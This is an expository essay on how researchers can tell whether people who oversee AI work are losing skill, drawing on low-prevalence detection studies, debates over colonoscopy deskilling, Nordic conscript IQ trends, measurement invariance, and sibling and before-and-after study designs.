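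An organisation can make targets seem more common without changing the real work. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on a medical-image labelling platform, where people labelled images of white blood cells that might be cancerous. In the ordinary stream, 20 percent of cells were cancerous. Some workers also received feedback on extra images with the same percentage, while others received feedback on extra images in which half the cells were cancerous. Those who received the half-cancerous set missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary stream. The planted images used in airport screening may work partly in this way, by making threats seem more common than they are. The benefit may be narrow, though. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planted targets mainly helped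 people find targets of the same kind.

Adding reviewers does not always solve the problem. Epping and colleagues also analysed an earlier experiment in which students missed 51.1 percent of cancerous cells when such cells made up 10 percent of the images. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate, because each student was more likely than not to be wrong about a cancerous cell and they shared the same bias.

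A visible failure may briefly reset people's expectations of an AI agent. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden bugs that came straight after an obvious failure by the agent, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

Better AI does not always make errors rarer for the human reviewer. Some systems decide most cases and pass only the difficult ones to people. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that such systems can send people a disproportionate share of whichever category was rare in the training data. In their experiment with 226 people, those who saw a very lopsided mix of galaxy images became less accurate on the common type, the reverse of the usual low-prevalence pattern. Exploratory analyses suggest this happened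 because participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their correct answers. A test with a fixed frequency of errors should therefore tell participants what that frequency is.

### The argument over skill reallocation

Doctors may also do worse at one part of a task because they now focus on another. This possibility came up in letters in the December 2025 issue of *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* about the study in which doctors whose clinics had introduced AI then found fewer precancerous growths when working without it. In their letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) warn against treating the result as a reason to retreat from AI.

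In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation". Automation bias is an immediate failure of judgement in which a clinician defers to a wrong suggestion. Skill reallocation develops over time, as a tool reliably takes over part of a task and clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. If an AI marks possible growths, for example, a doctor might spend less effort scanning every frame of the video and more on exposing the whole bowel lining, judging which growths matter and deciding what to do next. They think this shift becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. They recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

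Reallocation would still involve deskilling, because people lose skill at the parts of a task they practise less. The argument adds a possible gain elsewhere, but the letter gives no measurements of one. Another letter, by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors using AI moved their eyes a shorter distance over the bowel lining and more often mistook normal tissue for growths. Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that the doctors were waiting for the AI's markings instead of searching systematically. This is evidence against a benign reallocation but does not rule it out, because eye tracking does not measure how doctors move the instrument to expose more of the lining.

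In their reply, the colonoscopy researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They do not directly address the reallocation argument. To test that argument, researchers would have to score the whole procedure, including how much of the lining doctors examined and how well they classified what they found. Even a net gain might not help oversight, because a doctor has to keep scanning the video to notice a growth that the AI has failed to mark, and van de Sande and colleagues suggest that doctors might do less of this scanning.

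### Tests that separate the causes

| Cause | What has happened | Separating test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | The person lost a skill through lack of practice | Retest after weeks of unaided practice | Rewards and a warm-up change little, but practice restores the score |
| Never-skilling | AI did the work through which the person would have learned | Compare newcomers with veterans, and with newcomers who trained without AI | Newcomers who trained with AI do worse than both, and improve at a beginner's pace |
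| Automation bias | The person follows wrong advice or misses what the AI fails to flag | Give similar cases with correct, wrong and no advice | Misses cluster where the advice is wrong |
| Loss of situation awareness | The person has not followed the case | Allow a warm-up period with the case, or give a fresh one | The score recovers within the session |
| Lower effort or persistence | The person checks superficially or gives up early | Reward accuracy on planted errors | The score rises at once |
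| Attention moved elsewhere | The person concentrates on other parts of the task | Score every part of the task | One part gets worse while others improve |
| Low-prevalence effect | The person expects few errors and demands more evidence | Fix the frequency of errors and announce it | Catches and false alarms both change with the frequency, while d′ stays about the same |

Several causes can operate at once, and some of the tests, such as offering a reward, can affect more than one. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards helped people find rare targets, although rarity had the stronger influence. If someone improves after a reward, they may have been making little effort before, or the reward may have offset the low-prevalence effect. Testing people at two error frequencies, with and without a reward at each, would help separate these explanations. Comparing veterans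 with newcomers has a different weakness, since veterans have more experience of every kind. This is why the table includes newcomers who trained without AI.

### Two hard cases

Someone who uses AI for an hour and then loses it may do worse ten minutes later than people who never had it. This is not deskilling, because a skill the person already had will not fade after an hour without practice. More likely causes are lower effort, losing track of the case, or the awkwardness of changing how one works. Xu and colleagues predict a temporary drop of this kind among doctors who lose access to AI, without assuming that the doctors have lost basic diagnostic skills. Retesting people after a warm-up on other cases would show whether the drop lasts.

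The answer changes if the person was new to the task and the AI did most of the work during that hour. They may not have learned the task, which would be never-skilling on a small scale. The answer also changes if they had relied on the AI for three years. Deskilling depends on how long ago they last practised, which can be much longer than the ten minutes since the AI was turned off.

An expert who does badly without AI but recovers fully after a week of practice may still have been deskilled, because under the definition the loss must come from lack of practice but need not be permanent. The American rules for nuclear reactor operators similarly treat lapsed skill as recoverable, and require 40 supervised hours, or about a working week. How much such a loss matters to a hospital or software company depends on the emergency, because a week of practice can't help during an outage that lasts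 a day.

The recovery alone does not prove that the expert had lost skill. During the week she also caught up with current work, saw real errors again and got used to being tested. Colleagues who never relied on the AI could do the same week of practice and take the same tests, with the frequency of errors fixed and announced each time. If they improved as much as she did, her improvement could be put down to practising for the test, and her low first score would need another explanation.

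## Comparing cohorts, and whether their scores mean the same thing

To detect never-skilling, researchers have to compare people who entered a profession at different times. A cohort is a group of people who were born, or who entered a profession, in the same year. Norway and Denmark have given largely unchanged intelligence tests to successive birth cohorts of young men since the 1950s, and the results show how comparing cohorts can mislead.

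### Conscripts' scores in Norway and Denmark

Norway introduced its military test in 1954. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026) describes three timed parts that take 53 minutes altogether: arithmetic problems, a vocabulary test in which conscripts pick synonyms, and puzzles made of figures. Nearly every young man took the test until 2008, according to *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, in which RiotIQ, a company that sells intelligence tests, summarizes Norwegian research. After that, the military filtered out some men before the test and began to test women too.

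The best-known figures come from Bratsberg and Rogeberg's *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), which covers men born between 1962 and 1991. Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber* reports that average IQ rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989, and recovered slightly to 99.7 for those born in 1991. The analysis included only men born in Norway to two Norwegian-born parents, so an increase in immigrants among the conscripts cannot explain the fall.

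The usual IQ scale has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the drop of 2.9 points is about a fifth of a standard deviation. A study of a whole country's conscripts can detect a change that small. But a researcher comparing two cohorts of professionals would need about 420 people in each for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and a hospital may hire only a few radiologists a year.

Denmark's record is longer. Hegelund and colleagues used the scores of men born between 1940 and 2000, about 1.56 million of whom appeared before a draft board. The estimated gain shrank from 3.8 points among men born in the 1940s to 0.3 among those born in the 1970s. Scores then fell by an estimated 0.6 points among men born in the 1980s and 1.3 among those born in the 1990s.

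The data behind these estimates include complete scores only for men born in 1940–1958 and 1987–2000. The researchers filled the gap with a fitted curve, so the peak at the 1980 cohort is an estimate. Most of the loss in the last decade came in a single drop of 1.0 points between men born in 1991 and those born in 1992. The test moved from paper to computer at the same point, so the drop may reflect the new format rather than a fall in ability. Scores were flat after that, but exemptions may have hidden a real decline. The share of men excused before testing rose from 13 percent of those born in 1987 to about 20 percent in the youngest cohorts, and the excused men tended to be worse off in ways that correlate with intelligence.

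Cohort averages also correlate with almost anything else that changed steadily over the same years. Among Danish cohorts born between 1940 and 1980, average height and average test score had a correlation of 0.97, but among individual men the correlation was only 0.26. A chart of newcomers' average scores falling as their employers bought more AI could show an equally strong correlation, but it would be weak evidence that AI caused the decline.

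### Comparing newcomers at equal experience

People who oversee AI are most naturally grouped by the year they began the job. Suppose a company tests all its code reviewers in 2026 and finds that those who started in 2022 do worse than those who started in 2018. This is to be expected, since the earlier group has twice as much experience. A fairer comparison uses the 2018 group's results from 2022 and the 2022 group's results from 2026, when each group had worked for four years. That requires test results from 2022, so organisations have good reason to start testing before they need to make the comparison.

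Experience here should mean years in the job, rather than the number of cases a person has reviewed without AI. If AI has left newcomers with less practice, matching people on practice would miss the resulting loss of skill, which is part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

Matching on experience still leaves a problem, because three quantities are tied together:

entry year + years of experience = calendar year

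The 2018 entrants reached four years of experience in 2022, and the 2022 entrants in 2026. The groups therefore differ both in when they started and in when they took the test. If the company switched to new testing software in 2025, only the 2022 entrants used it. Conscript data have the same weakness. Armies test men at about the same age, so each birth cohort takes the test at a different time, and any effect of the Danish switch to computers looks like a difference between men born in 1991 and men born in 1992.

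Researchers call this the age-period-cohort problem, and testing more groups does not solve it. Suppose the company has four sets of results, expressed as d′, the measure of how well reviewers tell faulty work from sound work:

| Year of entry | Year of test | Experience | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2022 | 4 years | 1.6 |
| 2022 | 2026 | 4 years | 1.4 |
| 2018 | 2026 | 8 years | 1.8 |
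| 2022 | 2022 | 0 years | 1.2 |

At least two explanations fit all four results. Newcomers may be getting worse, with d′ 0.05 lower for each later year of entry and rising by 0.05 with each year of experience. Or newcomers may be as skilled as earlier ones were, while experience adds 0.10 a year and something lowers everyone's score by 0.05 each calendar year. In the first case, the company should change how it trains beginners. In the second, the whole workforce may be losing skill, or the test may be getting harder.

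The algebra shows why no amount of data can settle this. Write the score as

score = a × entry year + b × experience + c × calendar year + a constant

Adding any number k to a and to b, and subtracting k from c, leaves every predicted score the same, because entry year plus experience minus calendar year is always zero. The two explanations above differ by a k of 0.05.

To choose between them, a researcher has to make an assumption that the scores cannot prove. For example, if reviewers' skill normally levels off after ten years, a change in the scores of people well past that point would reflect the calendar year, and the researcher could subtract it from the newcomers' results. This works only if veterans' skill has in fact levelled off and the calendar effect is the same for both groups. The effect would differ if, for instance, newcomers used a tool all day that veterans ignored.

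The problem affects straight-line trends but not sudden bends. If every cohort improved steadily until 2023 and then declined, regardless of experience, no choice of k could remove that bend or attribute it to entry year. Yearly tests that begin before a tool arrives are therefore much more useful than two tests four years apart, because they would show when scores changed. However, a new test format introduced in the year of the change could produce the same bend.

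### What it takes for a score to keep its meaning

Comparing cohorts makes sense only if the test works the same way in each one. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, which means that people of equal ability have the same expected score whichever cohort they belong to. The cohorts may still differ in average ability, and the researcher wants to find out whether they do.

Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, explain how to test the condition when an examination has several parts. The method assumes that all the parts depend on a common ability, which nobody can observe directly. For each part:

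score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale, which usually means average. The loading is how many points each extra unit of ability adds. The error covers luck and any skill that only this part requires. If the intercept is lower in the later cohort, everyone in that cohort scores lower, by the same amount, than an equally able person in the earlier one. If the loading differs, the size of the distortion depends on the person's ability.

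Suppose a company tests its programmers on three kinds of planted error: faults in logic, security holes, and mistakes in code that uses an old framework. Each part is worth 100 points, and the earlier cohort averages 60 on each. The company then stops using the framework. Later recruits have never seen it, so they find the third part harder even if they review code just as well. The table compares this case with a real fall in ability of 0.6 standard deviations, and with a mixture of the two.

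| Part of the test | Loading | Earlier cohort | Later cohort: ability fell by 0.6 | Later cohort: framework part got harder | Later cohort: half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 8 | 60 | 55.2 | 60 | 57.6 |
| Security | 6 | 60 | 56.4 | 60 | 58.2 |
| Old framework | 6 | 60 | 56.4 | 48 | 52.2 |
| Total | | 180 | 168 | 168 | 168 |

The total falls by 12 points in every case, so a manager needs the scores on the separate parts to tell these situations apart. When ability falls, the parts should drop by 4.8, 3.6 and 3.6 points, in proportion to their loadings. When the framework part becomes harder, the whole 12-point drop is in that part. In the mixed case, we can infer from the logic and security scores that ability fell by 0.3, which accounts for 1.8 of the 7.8 points lost on the framework part. The other 6 must come from a lower intercept.

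This reasoning depends on scores from most of the test still meaning the same thing. We would also see averages of 60, 60 and 48 if ability had fallen by two standard deviations while the logic and security parts had become 16 and 12 points easier. We can't rule this out from the scores alone, but it is far less plausible if nobody has changed those parts.

The method also can't distinguish a loss of ability from anything else that lowers the score on each part in proportion to that part's loading. A general loss of effort could come close to doing that. Conscripts have a reason not to try, since Danish men need at least 28 of the 78 points to be considered for service. But Wahlkrantz and Melin cite a Danish study in which less motivated men generally did better on the test than more motivated ones, which suggests that deliberate failure was not lowering scores much.

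Researchers fit the model to both cohorts and require its parameters to be equal in stages, starting with the loadings. If the fit becomes much worse when they also require equal intercepts, the cohorts' scores are not directly comparable. Many researchers have skipped this check. Wicherts and Dolan report that among 110 studies of measurement invariance published in 2005, 69 concluded that invariance held, but only 16 of those had ruled out a difference in intercepts.

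Failing to compare intercepts can change the conclusion. Earlier researchers had compared immigrant children with other children on a Dutch intelligence test, found equal loadings, and concluded that the test had little bias. Wicherts and Dolan also compared the intercepts and found severe bias.

### What fell in Norway

*Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) applied this kind of analysis to five intelligence tests. It used Dutch data, including results from an adult test between 1967 and 1999, and reanalysed two sets of scores published by others. Measurement invariance did not hold between cohorts. Some parts of the tests had become easier or harder for people of equal ability, so the gains in scores could not simply be read as gains in the abilities the tests were meant to measure.

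The fall in Norwegian scores has a similar problem. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) examined each part of the conscript test separately. The rise in total scores until 1993, when men born in 1975 turned 18, came mainly from the figure puzzles, and the later fall came mainly from the word and number tests. The researchers attribute the fall to these specific abilities and to changes in how the test worked, not to a decline in general mental ability. They warn against using the scores to track people over long periods without correcting for changes in the test.

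Comparing brothers, as Bratsberg and Rogeberg did, does not solve this problem, because a younger brother who takes the same outdated test is at the same disadvantage as the rest of his cohort.

According to RiotIQ, the researchers suspect that the test's vocabulary has become old-fashioned. Arithmetic scores have fallen below their 1957 level, and the researchers suggest that this is because Norwegian schools moved away from calculating by hand and towards mathematical concepts. A reader commenting on RiotIQ's summary also blames calculators, which have given people less reason to practise.

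The suggestion about calculators is untested, and the arithmetic part of the test has also changed. Wahlkrantz and Melin report that the military modernised it in the mid-1960s, made it multiple-choice in the 1990s and moved the whole test to computers in 2011. Scores peaked in 1993, which may have been close to the switch to multiple choice. But that switch doesn't obviously explain the fall, because being able to guess would usually raise scores.

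If calculators did contribute, they are an early example of what people now fear from AI. It would be little comfort that general intelligence had not declined, because someone who has to notice a wrong total in an AI-generated budget needs arithmetic. An employer should want to know about a decline in that specific skill.

The vocabulary scores are different, because a young man who doesn't know an obsolete word has lost nothing that matters for most jobs. Yet both declines can appear in the factor model as a lower intercept on one part of the test. Wicherts and Dolan make the general point that such a difference counts as bias only if the test is meant to measure the broad ability. If it is meant to measure the specific skill, the difference may be genuine. The model can show on which part of the test scores changed, but someone who knows the work has to decide whether the missing skill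 still matters.

### Gains among Austrian pilots and controllers

Scores for a profession can move differently from those for the population. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, by Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, reports scores for 204 people, nearly all of them military pilots or air traffic controllers, whom the Austrian armed forces tested between 1992 and 2016. Average scores rose on all twelve parts of the test between 1992 and 2007, although some gains were small enough to be due to chance. Only three parts have results for the whole period. Verbal fluency rose by 0.32 IQ points a year and short-term memory for digits by about half as much, while verbal analogies fell by 0.30 points a year.

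Some of the gains are too large to take literally. Scores on arithmetic word problems rose by 2.37 points a year up to 2007, which would be about 24 points in a decade. The researchers warn against trusting the exact size of such changes in a small sample. They also did not have test-takers' answers to individual questions, so they could not check whether the test measured the same thing in each cohort.

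The sample includes only candidates who passed a demanding selection process. An air force that keeps its entry standard high can recruit capable people even while the national average falls, so these results do not contradict the Norwegian ones. They show why an organisation should not assume its recruits follow the national trend. The candidates took the test before their careers began, so the results do not measure skill lost on the job.

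Oberleiter and colleagues add that general ability probably explains less of the difference among high performers, who tend to be more specialised. If this also holds for expert reviewers, a reviewer's skill at finding security holes will poorly predict how well they notice a flawed statistical test, and a single overall score will leave out a lot.

### Test results since 2022

A few large testing programmes have published results from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but none of them isolates the effect of AI.

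*Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) analysed American results from 2023. In one study, 186 people aged 16 to 90 took both the old and the new edition of a widely used adult intelligence test, about four weeks apart on average. The order varied so that practice would not favour either edition. Each edition compares people with the population of its own time, so if the population has improved, the same person will get a higher IQ from the old edition, which sets a lower standard.

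The difference implied that scores were still rising, but by 1.2 points per decade instead of the usual three. A second study, of 98 sixteen-year-olds, gave the same figure. The samples were small, and the pandemic came between the periods when the publisher collected its comparison data. ChatGPT had also been available for at most a little over a year when the participants took the tests, which left very little time for AI to change a population's abilities.

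The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, published in 2024, has the same timing problem because most of its data come from 2022 and 2023.

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, is more recent. *3 Takeaways From the Latest PISA Test of Reading, Math, and Science* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that results declined globally in all three subjects in 2025. *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that pupils in most industrialised countries read worse than those tested three years earlier. The pupils tested in 2025 were about 12 when ChatGPT appeared, so many could have used AI for much of their secondary schooling.

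They were also about 10 when the pandemic closed schools. In *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance* (2026), Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, blames excessive use of AI, but also shorter attention spans and a global shortage of teachers. Euronews' *Pupils getting worse at reading, maths and science, PISA study shows* (2026) links the results to digitalisation more broadly. The education writer Stephen Downes points out in *PISA 2025* (2026) that the OECD's announcement mentions socio-economic factors, digital distraction and AI, but not Covid.

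The timing also weakens the case that AI lowered scores. Education International calls the previous drop, in 2022, unprecedented, and pupils took that year's tests before ChatGPT could have affected their education. Whatever caused that drop may have continued to lower scores. Sawchuk reports that reading scores in the United Kingdom held steady between 2022 and 2025. British pupils also had access to AI, so access alone does not determine whether scores fall, although other changes in British schools may have offset any harm.

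The age-period-cohort problem applies here too, because PISA tests a single age group in each round. Later rounds may help separate the effects of the pandemic from those of AI. Pupils who turn 15 around 2030 had barely started school when the pandemic began, but AI will have been available for most of their education. If scores keep falling among pupils whose schooling the pandemic hardly affected, the pandemic will become a less likely explanation. Phones, teacher shortages and whatever else has changed by then would still be possible explanations alongside AI.

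PISA also measures basic academic skills, which are only part of what someone needs to check an AI system's work. Downes quotes the OECD as reporting that almost two-thirds of pupils reached the relevant standard in computational problem solving, but only half of all pupils both reached it and showed basic proficiency in reading, mathematics and science. Roughly one pupil in seven could therefore solve the computational problems but lacked basic proficiency in at least one of the other subjects, and an average across all these skills would hide that group.

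### Making a test that works for later cohorts

An organisation that wants to compare its 2022 entrants with those of 2030 needs to give both groups some identical cases, which test designers call anchor items. The anchors must stay secret, or later cohorts may learn the answers in advance. The Nordic armies keep their tests confidential for similar reasons, but Wahlkrantz and Melin found that this secrecy has limited what outsiders can learn about the tests' quality. An organisation could avoid this problem by letting an independent researcher examine the items under a confidentiality agreement.

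An anchor can go out of date even if it is kept unchanged, as the old Norwegian words may have done. The organisation therefore needs several anchors for each class of error, and should check whether any have become harder relative to the rest. If later entrants do as well as their predecessors on nine security cases but much worse on the tenth, an expert should examine that case. It may involve an obsolete tool, or it may require a skill that the newcomers lack.

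When old cases need replacing, the same people should take the old and new sets in one testing round, with half starting on each, as in the American comparison of test editions. This shows how much harder the new set is. Changes in format also need a direct comparison. If Denmark had randomly assigned half its conscripts to take the test on paper and half on computers in the year of the switch, researchers would know how much of the sudden one-point drop came from the format.

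Scores for different skills should also stay separate until an analysis shows that combining them is reasonable. For overseers, this could mean a separate d′ for each class of planted error. A researcher who fitted the factor model to catch rates alone could mistake newcomers' greater reluctance to raise an alarm for lower ability. Each class needs enough cases to give a reasonably precise d′, so an organisation may have to test only the few classes that matter most.

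The test must also be hard enough. Wahlkrantz and Melin cite research finding that the Norwegian figure puzzles measure poorly at the upper end, possibly because the best conscripts get nearly everything right. A reviewer who scores near the maximum could likewise lose considerable skill before her score fell.

Few employers will have enough reviewers to fit a factor model properly. The Austrian study had 204 participants over 25 years, and its researchers caution that such models become less reliable as samples shrink. Hospitals or companies that use the same anchors could pool their results. A small organisation working alone can still compare its cohorts case by case, as long as it gives little weight to small differences.

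Finally, someone has to supervise the test. All four Nordic armies that Wahlkrantz and Melin reviewed test people in supervised groups, but Norway is exploring unsupervised tests at home. AI makes cheating at home much easier, and the resulting error would differ between cohorts. People taking a home test in 2026 can ask a chatbot, which people in 2018 could not do, so scores could stay level or even rise while unaided skill declined. For code reviewers, supervision should cover the computer as well as the room, since an editor or search engine with built-in AI can supply an answer even when the reviewer doesn't intend to cheat.

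## Comparing siblings, colleagues and the same person over time

A group's average score can fall even if nobody has become less able, because the group now contains different people. Researchers call this a composition effect. Suppose half of a country's conscripts come from families whose sons average 105 on an intelligence test, and half from families whose sons average 95, so the overall average is 100. If the lower-scoring families have more children and supply 70 percent of conscripts a generation later, the average falls to 98, even though sons from each kind of family score the same as before. The average score of a hospital's staff could fall in the same way if the hospital became less selective in hiring around the time it introduced AI.

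Comparing people within the same family or team removes this effect. The method has its own weaknesses, some of which are worse in a workplace than in a family.

### Which causes could affect brothers differently

Some researchers blamed the fall in IQ scores on a change in the makeup of the population. They argued that less able parents were having more children, and that improvements in schooling, nutrition and health had hidden the resulting decline until those improvements ran out. Wahlkrantz and Melin report that two researchers explained falling scores among Finnish conscripts this way.

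Bratsberg and Rogeberg used data on brothers to test whether composition explained the decline. Full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, and the younger brother does not systematically get worse ones. If composition explained the whole decline, a boy born in 1985 should score no worse than his brother born in 1977, apart from the small disadvantage that younger siblings usually have. They sorted the proposed causes by whether each could make brothers' scores differ.

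| Proposed cause of falling scores | Could it lower a younger brother's score relative to his older brother's? |
|---|---|
| Less able parents have more children | No, because brothers have the same parents |
| More conscripts come from immigrant families | No, because brothers share a background |
| Schools teach less calculation by hand | Yes, if teaching changed between their school years |
| People rely on digital tools for calculation | Yes, if the tools spread between their school years |
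| The words in the test go out of date | Yes, because the younger brother takes the test later |

### The decline within Norwegian families

Bratsberg and Rogeberg measured the trend across families by averaging the scores of first-born sons in each birth year. Using only first-borns kept birth order from affecting the result. Their scores rose and then fell, much as those of all conscripts did.

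For the trend within families, they linked the military's scores to official records of parents and siblings. Their simpler approach amounts to this model:

score = family effect + birth-year effect + birth-order effect + error

The family effect is everything that brothers share, including their parents' education and income. It is the same for both brothers, so subtracting one brother's score from the other's removes it. The remaining difference comes from their birth years, their birth order and luck.

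A younger brother is later in both birth order and birth year, but the two effects can be separated because the age gap between brothers varies across families. Suppose that being born second lowers a score by 2 points and each later birth year lowers it by 0.2. Second sons born two years after their brothers will then score 2.4 points lower on average, and those born eight years after will score 3.6 points lower. The six extra years account for the extra 1.2 points, or 0.2 a year, and the 2 points left after subtracting 0.2 for each year between the brothers must come from birth order. This assumes that families who wait longer between children do not differ in some other way that affects the difference between brothers' scores.

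With this approach, which used all the available scores, Bratsberg and Rogeberg found that scores within families rose, peaked around 1975 and then fell, but by much less than scores across families. They then used only families whose first two children were boys, and accounted for three complications.

Regression to the mean is one way a comparison of brothers can mislead. A boy with a top score tends to have brothers who score above average but below him, because they share some of his luck, such as his parents, but not all of it. If brothers' scores had a correlation of 0.5 on a test with an average of 100, the brothers of boys who scored 120 would average 110. If the boys who scored 120 were the older brothers, a researcher who treated their scores as their families' level would mistake this gap for a ten-point decline.

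The effect of birth order could also change over time. For instance, later-born children may have become more likely to finish high school, which would raise their test scores. A model that assumed a constant disadvantage would then make the later birth years look better than they were and understate the decline.

Finally, more men had no score towards the end of the period, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers. The averages for the youngest cohorts therefore left out many men who would probably have done badly. Exemptions may have had the same effect in Denmark. An employer can check for this problem by looking at the earlier scores of reviewers who stopped taking a test. If those scores were low, the average for the remaining reviewers will be too high.

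After these adjustments, the trends within and across families coincided fully. That result depends on the adjustments and on one type of family, so it is somewhat uncertain that the whole decline arose within families. The evidence that some of it did is much stronger, since even the simpler model found a decline between brothers, which a change in composition cannot produce. Bratsberg and Rogeberg also looked directly at who was having children and found that more able men had more children than less able men.

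Bratsberg and Rogeberg conclude that the cause was environmental, meaning something that changed over time and affected brothers differently. This broad category includes changes in the test itself. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* also finds no support for environmental causes that vary only between families. It does not identify which of the remaining causes was responsible and leaves that to future research.

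### A different pattern in American families

Data from the United States suggest the opposite. *It Runs in the Family* (Wänström, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work on a national survey, which found that most of the rise in children's scores was between families. In the paper's own analysis of more than 9,000 children from the survey, those from families whose first child was born later scored higher in mathematics and reading and improved faster as they grew up.

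All the mothers in the survey were born between 1957 and 1964, and their first children were born between 1970 and 2007, so a later first birth mostly means an older mother. Women who have children later tend to have had more education, so some of this apparent rise over time may reflect differences in the mothers' education. The survey also tested children aged 5 to 15, during a period of rising scores, so it does not contradict the Norwegian finding of a decline among young men.

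*Family-level intelligence and maternal health* (Wänström, O’Keefe and colleagues, 2025) attributes about 32 percent of the variation in the same survey's mathematics scores to differences between families and 21 percent to differences between children in the same family. The rest is variation between repeated tests of the same child. Comparing siblings would thus remove about three-fifths of the lasting differences between children, but the other two-fifths could still distort the result.

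### Why brothers tested before and after AI are not enough

Suppose an older brother took a reasoning test in 2021 and his younger brother took it in 2026 and did worse. AI could be the reason, but so could the pandemic, a new curriculum or anything else that changed in those five years. In the Norwegian model, the birth-year effect includes all of these. If everyone born in a given year had the same access to AI, comparing brothers could not separate its influence from the rest, however many pairs were tested.

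In Norway, researchers have isolated particular causes by comparing people of the same age whose exposure differed. Brinch and Galloway, in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, used a reform that extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, which municipalities introduced in different years between 1955 and 1972. They compared the change in scores in municipalities that introduced the reform in a given year with the change over the same period in those that did not. Scores were already rising by about 0.2 points with each birth year, so comparing men before and after the reform in one place would have counted some of that rise as an effect of schooling. They found that the extra schooling substantially raised IQ at about age 19.

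Two problems in their study also apply to research on AI. In many municipalities, some pupils in the last year group before the reform had already moved to the new kind of school. Brinch and Galloway left that group out of their main analysis, because counting partly exposed people as unexposed makes an effect look smaller. Many employees likewise used chatbots on their own accounts before their employer bought an official tool. The reform also standardised the curriculum, so the additional years of schooling may not explain its whole effect. If a company introduces AI and raises everyone's quota of reviews in the same month, a comparison with other companies will measure the combined effect of both changes.

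Researchers have traced a decline in ability to a technology before. Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2019), in *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, used the uneven spread of cable television across Norwegian municipalities to estimate its effects. Boys with more exposure to commercial television had lower cognitive ability and were less likely to finish high school, probably because light entertainment took time away from more stimulating activities. The worry that AI takes away practice is similar.

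A sibling study of AI would need the same kind of contrast inside families: siblings who used AI to different degrees during the same years. The model would become:

score = family effect + birth-year effect + birth-order effect + b × AI use + error

Here b is the change in score for each additional unit of AI use. Twins would be especially useful because they are the same age. *Recreational Screen Use and Internalizing Problems from Preadolescence to Young Adulthood* used this approach to examine whether screen use contributes to problems such as anxiety, following about 22,000 Swedish twins from age 9 to 24. Nobody appears to have published a sibling or twin study of AI use and skill.

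Many families would contribute little to such a study. *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies* explains that the design excludes families with only one child and relies on siblings who differ. Families where the parents ban AI for all their children, or allow it for all of them, provide no direct evidence about the effect. The estimate would come mostly from families where one child used AI and another did not, and AI might affect those children differently from others.

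### The same person before and after adoption

Few employers can compare siblings, but they can compare each employee with their earlier self. This controls for everything stable about the person, including talent and education, though it can reveal only deskilling (losing a skill), not never-skilling (failing to develop one).

People also change for other reasons between two tests. They gain experience, move to different work, and get better at the test by taking it. An employer therefore needs results over the same period from colleagues who have not yet adopted the tool. Suppose the scores, again expressed as d′, are as follows:

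| | First test | Second test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who adopted AI in between | 1.80 | 1.60 | −0.20 |
| Colleagues who had not yet adopted it | 1.70 | 1.80 | +0.10 |
| Estimated effect of AI | | | −0.30 |

Looking only at the adopters would miss a third of the loss, because they would probably have improved by 0.10 without AI. If the colleagues had improved by 0.30 and the adopters by nothing, the estimated effect would be the same, but the adopters' own scores would have shown no decline. The calculation assumes that both groups would have improved equally without AI. Testing both groups several times before the tool arrives would show whether they had been improving equally until then.

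Practice effects can still bias this comparison. Taking a test without AI gives people a little practice at working without it, which may help those who rarely do so more than it helps everyone else. Retesting would then hide some of the loss. To check, an employer could give half of each group only the second test. The practice effect in each group is the difference in second-test scores between people who took both tests and people who took only the second. The employer can then see whether it is larger among AI users.

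Regression to the mean distorts before-and-after comparisons when the first test influences who gets the tool. Suppose reviewers average 1.6 on that test, and a company gives AI first to its best performers, who averaged 2.0. If half of the variation in scores is luck, these reviewers will average about 1.8 next time without having lost any skill. If the company instead gave the tool to its weakest reviewers, their scores would rise, which could hide real deskilling. Testing everyone again after the adopters are chosen, but before they start using the tool, gives a fairer baseline.

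### Colleagues with different exposure

The other workplace version compares teammates who use AI to different degrees. They share a manager, a type of work and usually a testing session, so these can't explain differences in their scores. This comparison can include newcomers. If two recruits join a team in the same month, and one has AI from the start while the other waits a year for a licence, comparing them is fairly close to comparing twins.

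But the recruits may differ in ways that influence which of them uses AI. The less confident or the more ambitious one might use it more. *What Is the Causal Interpretation of Sibling Comparison Designs?* (2020) describes the idea behind sibling studies, that comparing siblings can sometimes be equivalent to comparing interchangeable people, as a randomised trial does. For teammates, that would require the reason for their different exposure to AI to be unrelated to their skill. A delayed licence might qualify, and random allocation certainly would, but personal preference probably would not.

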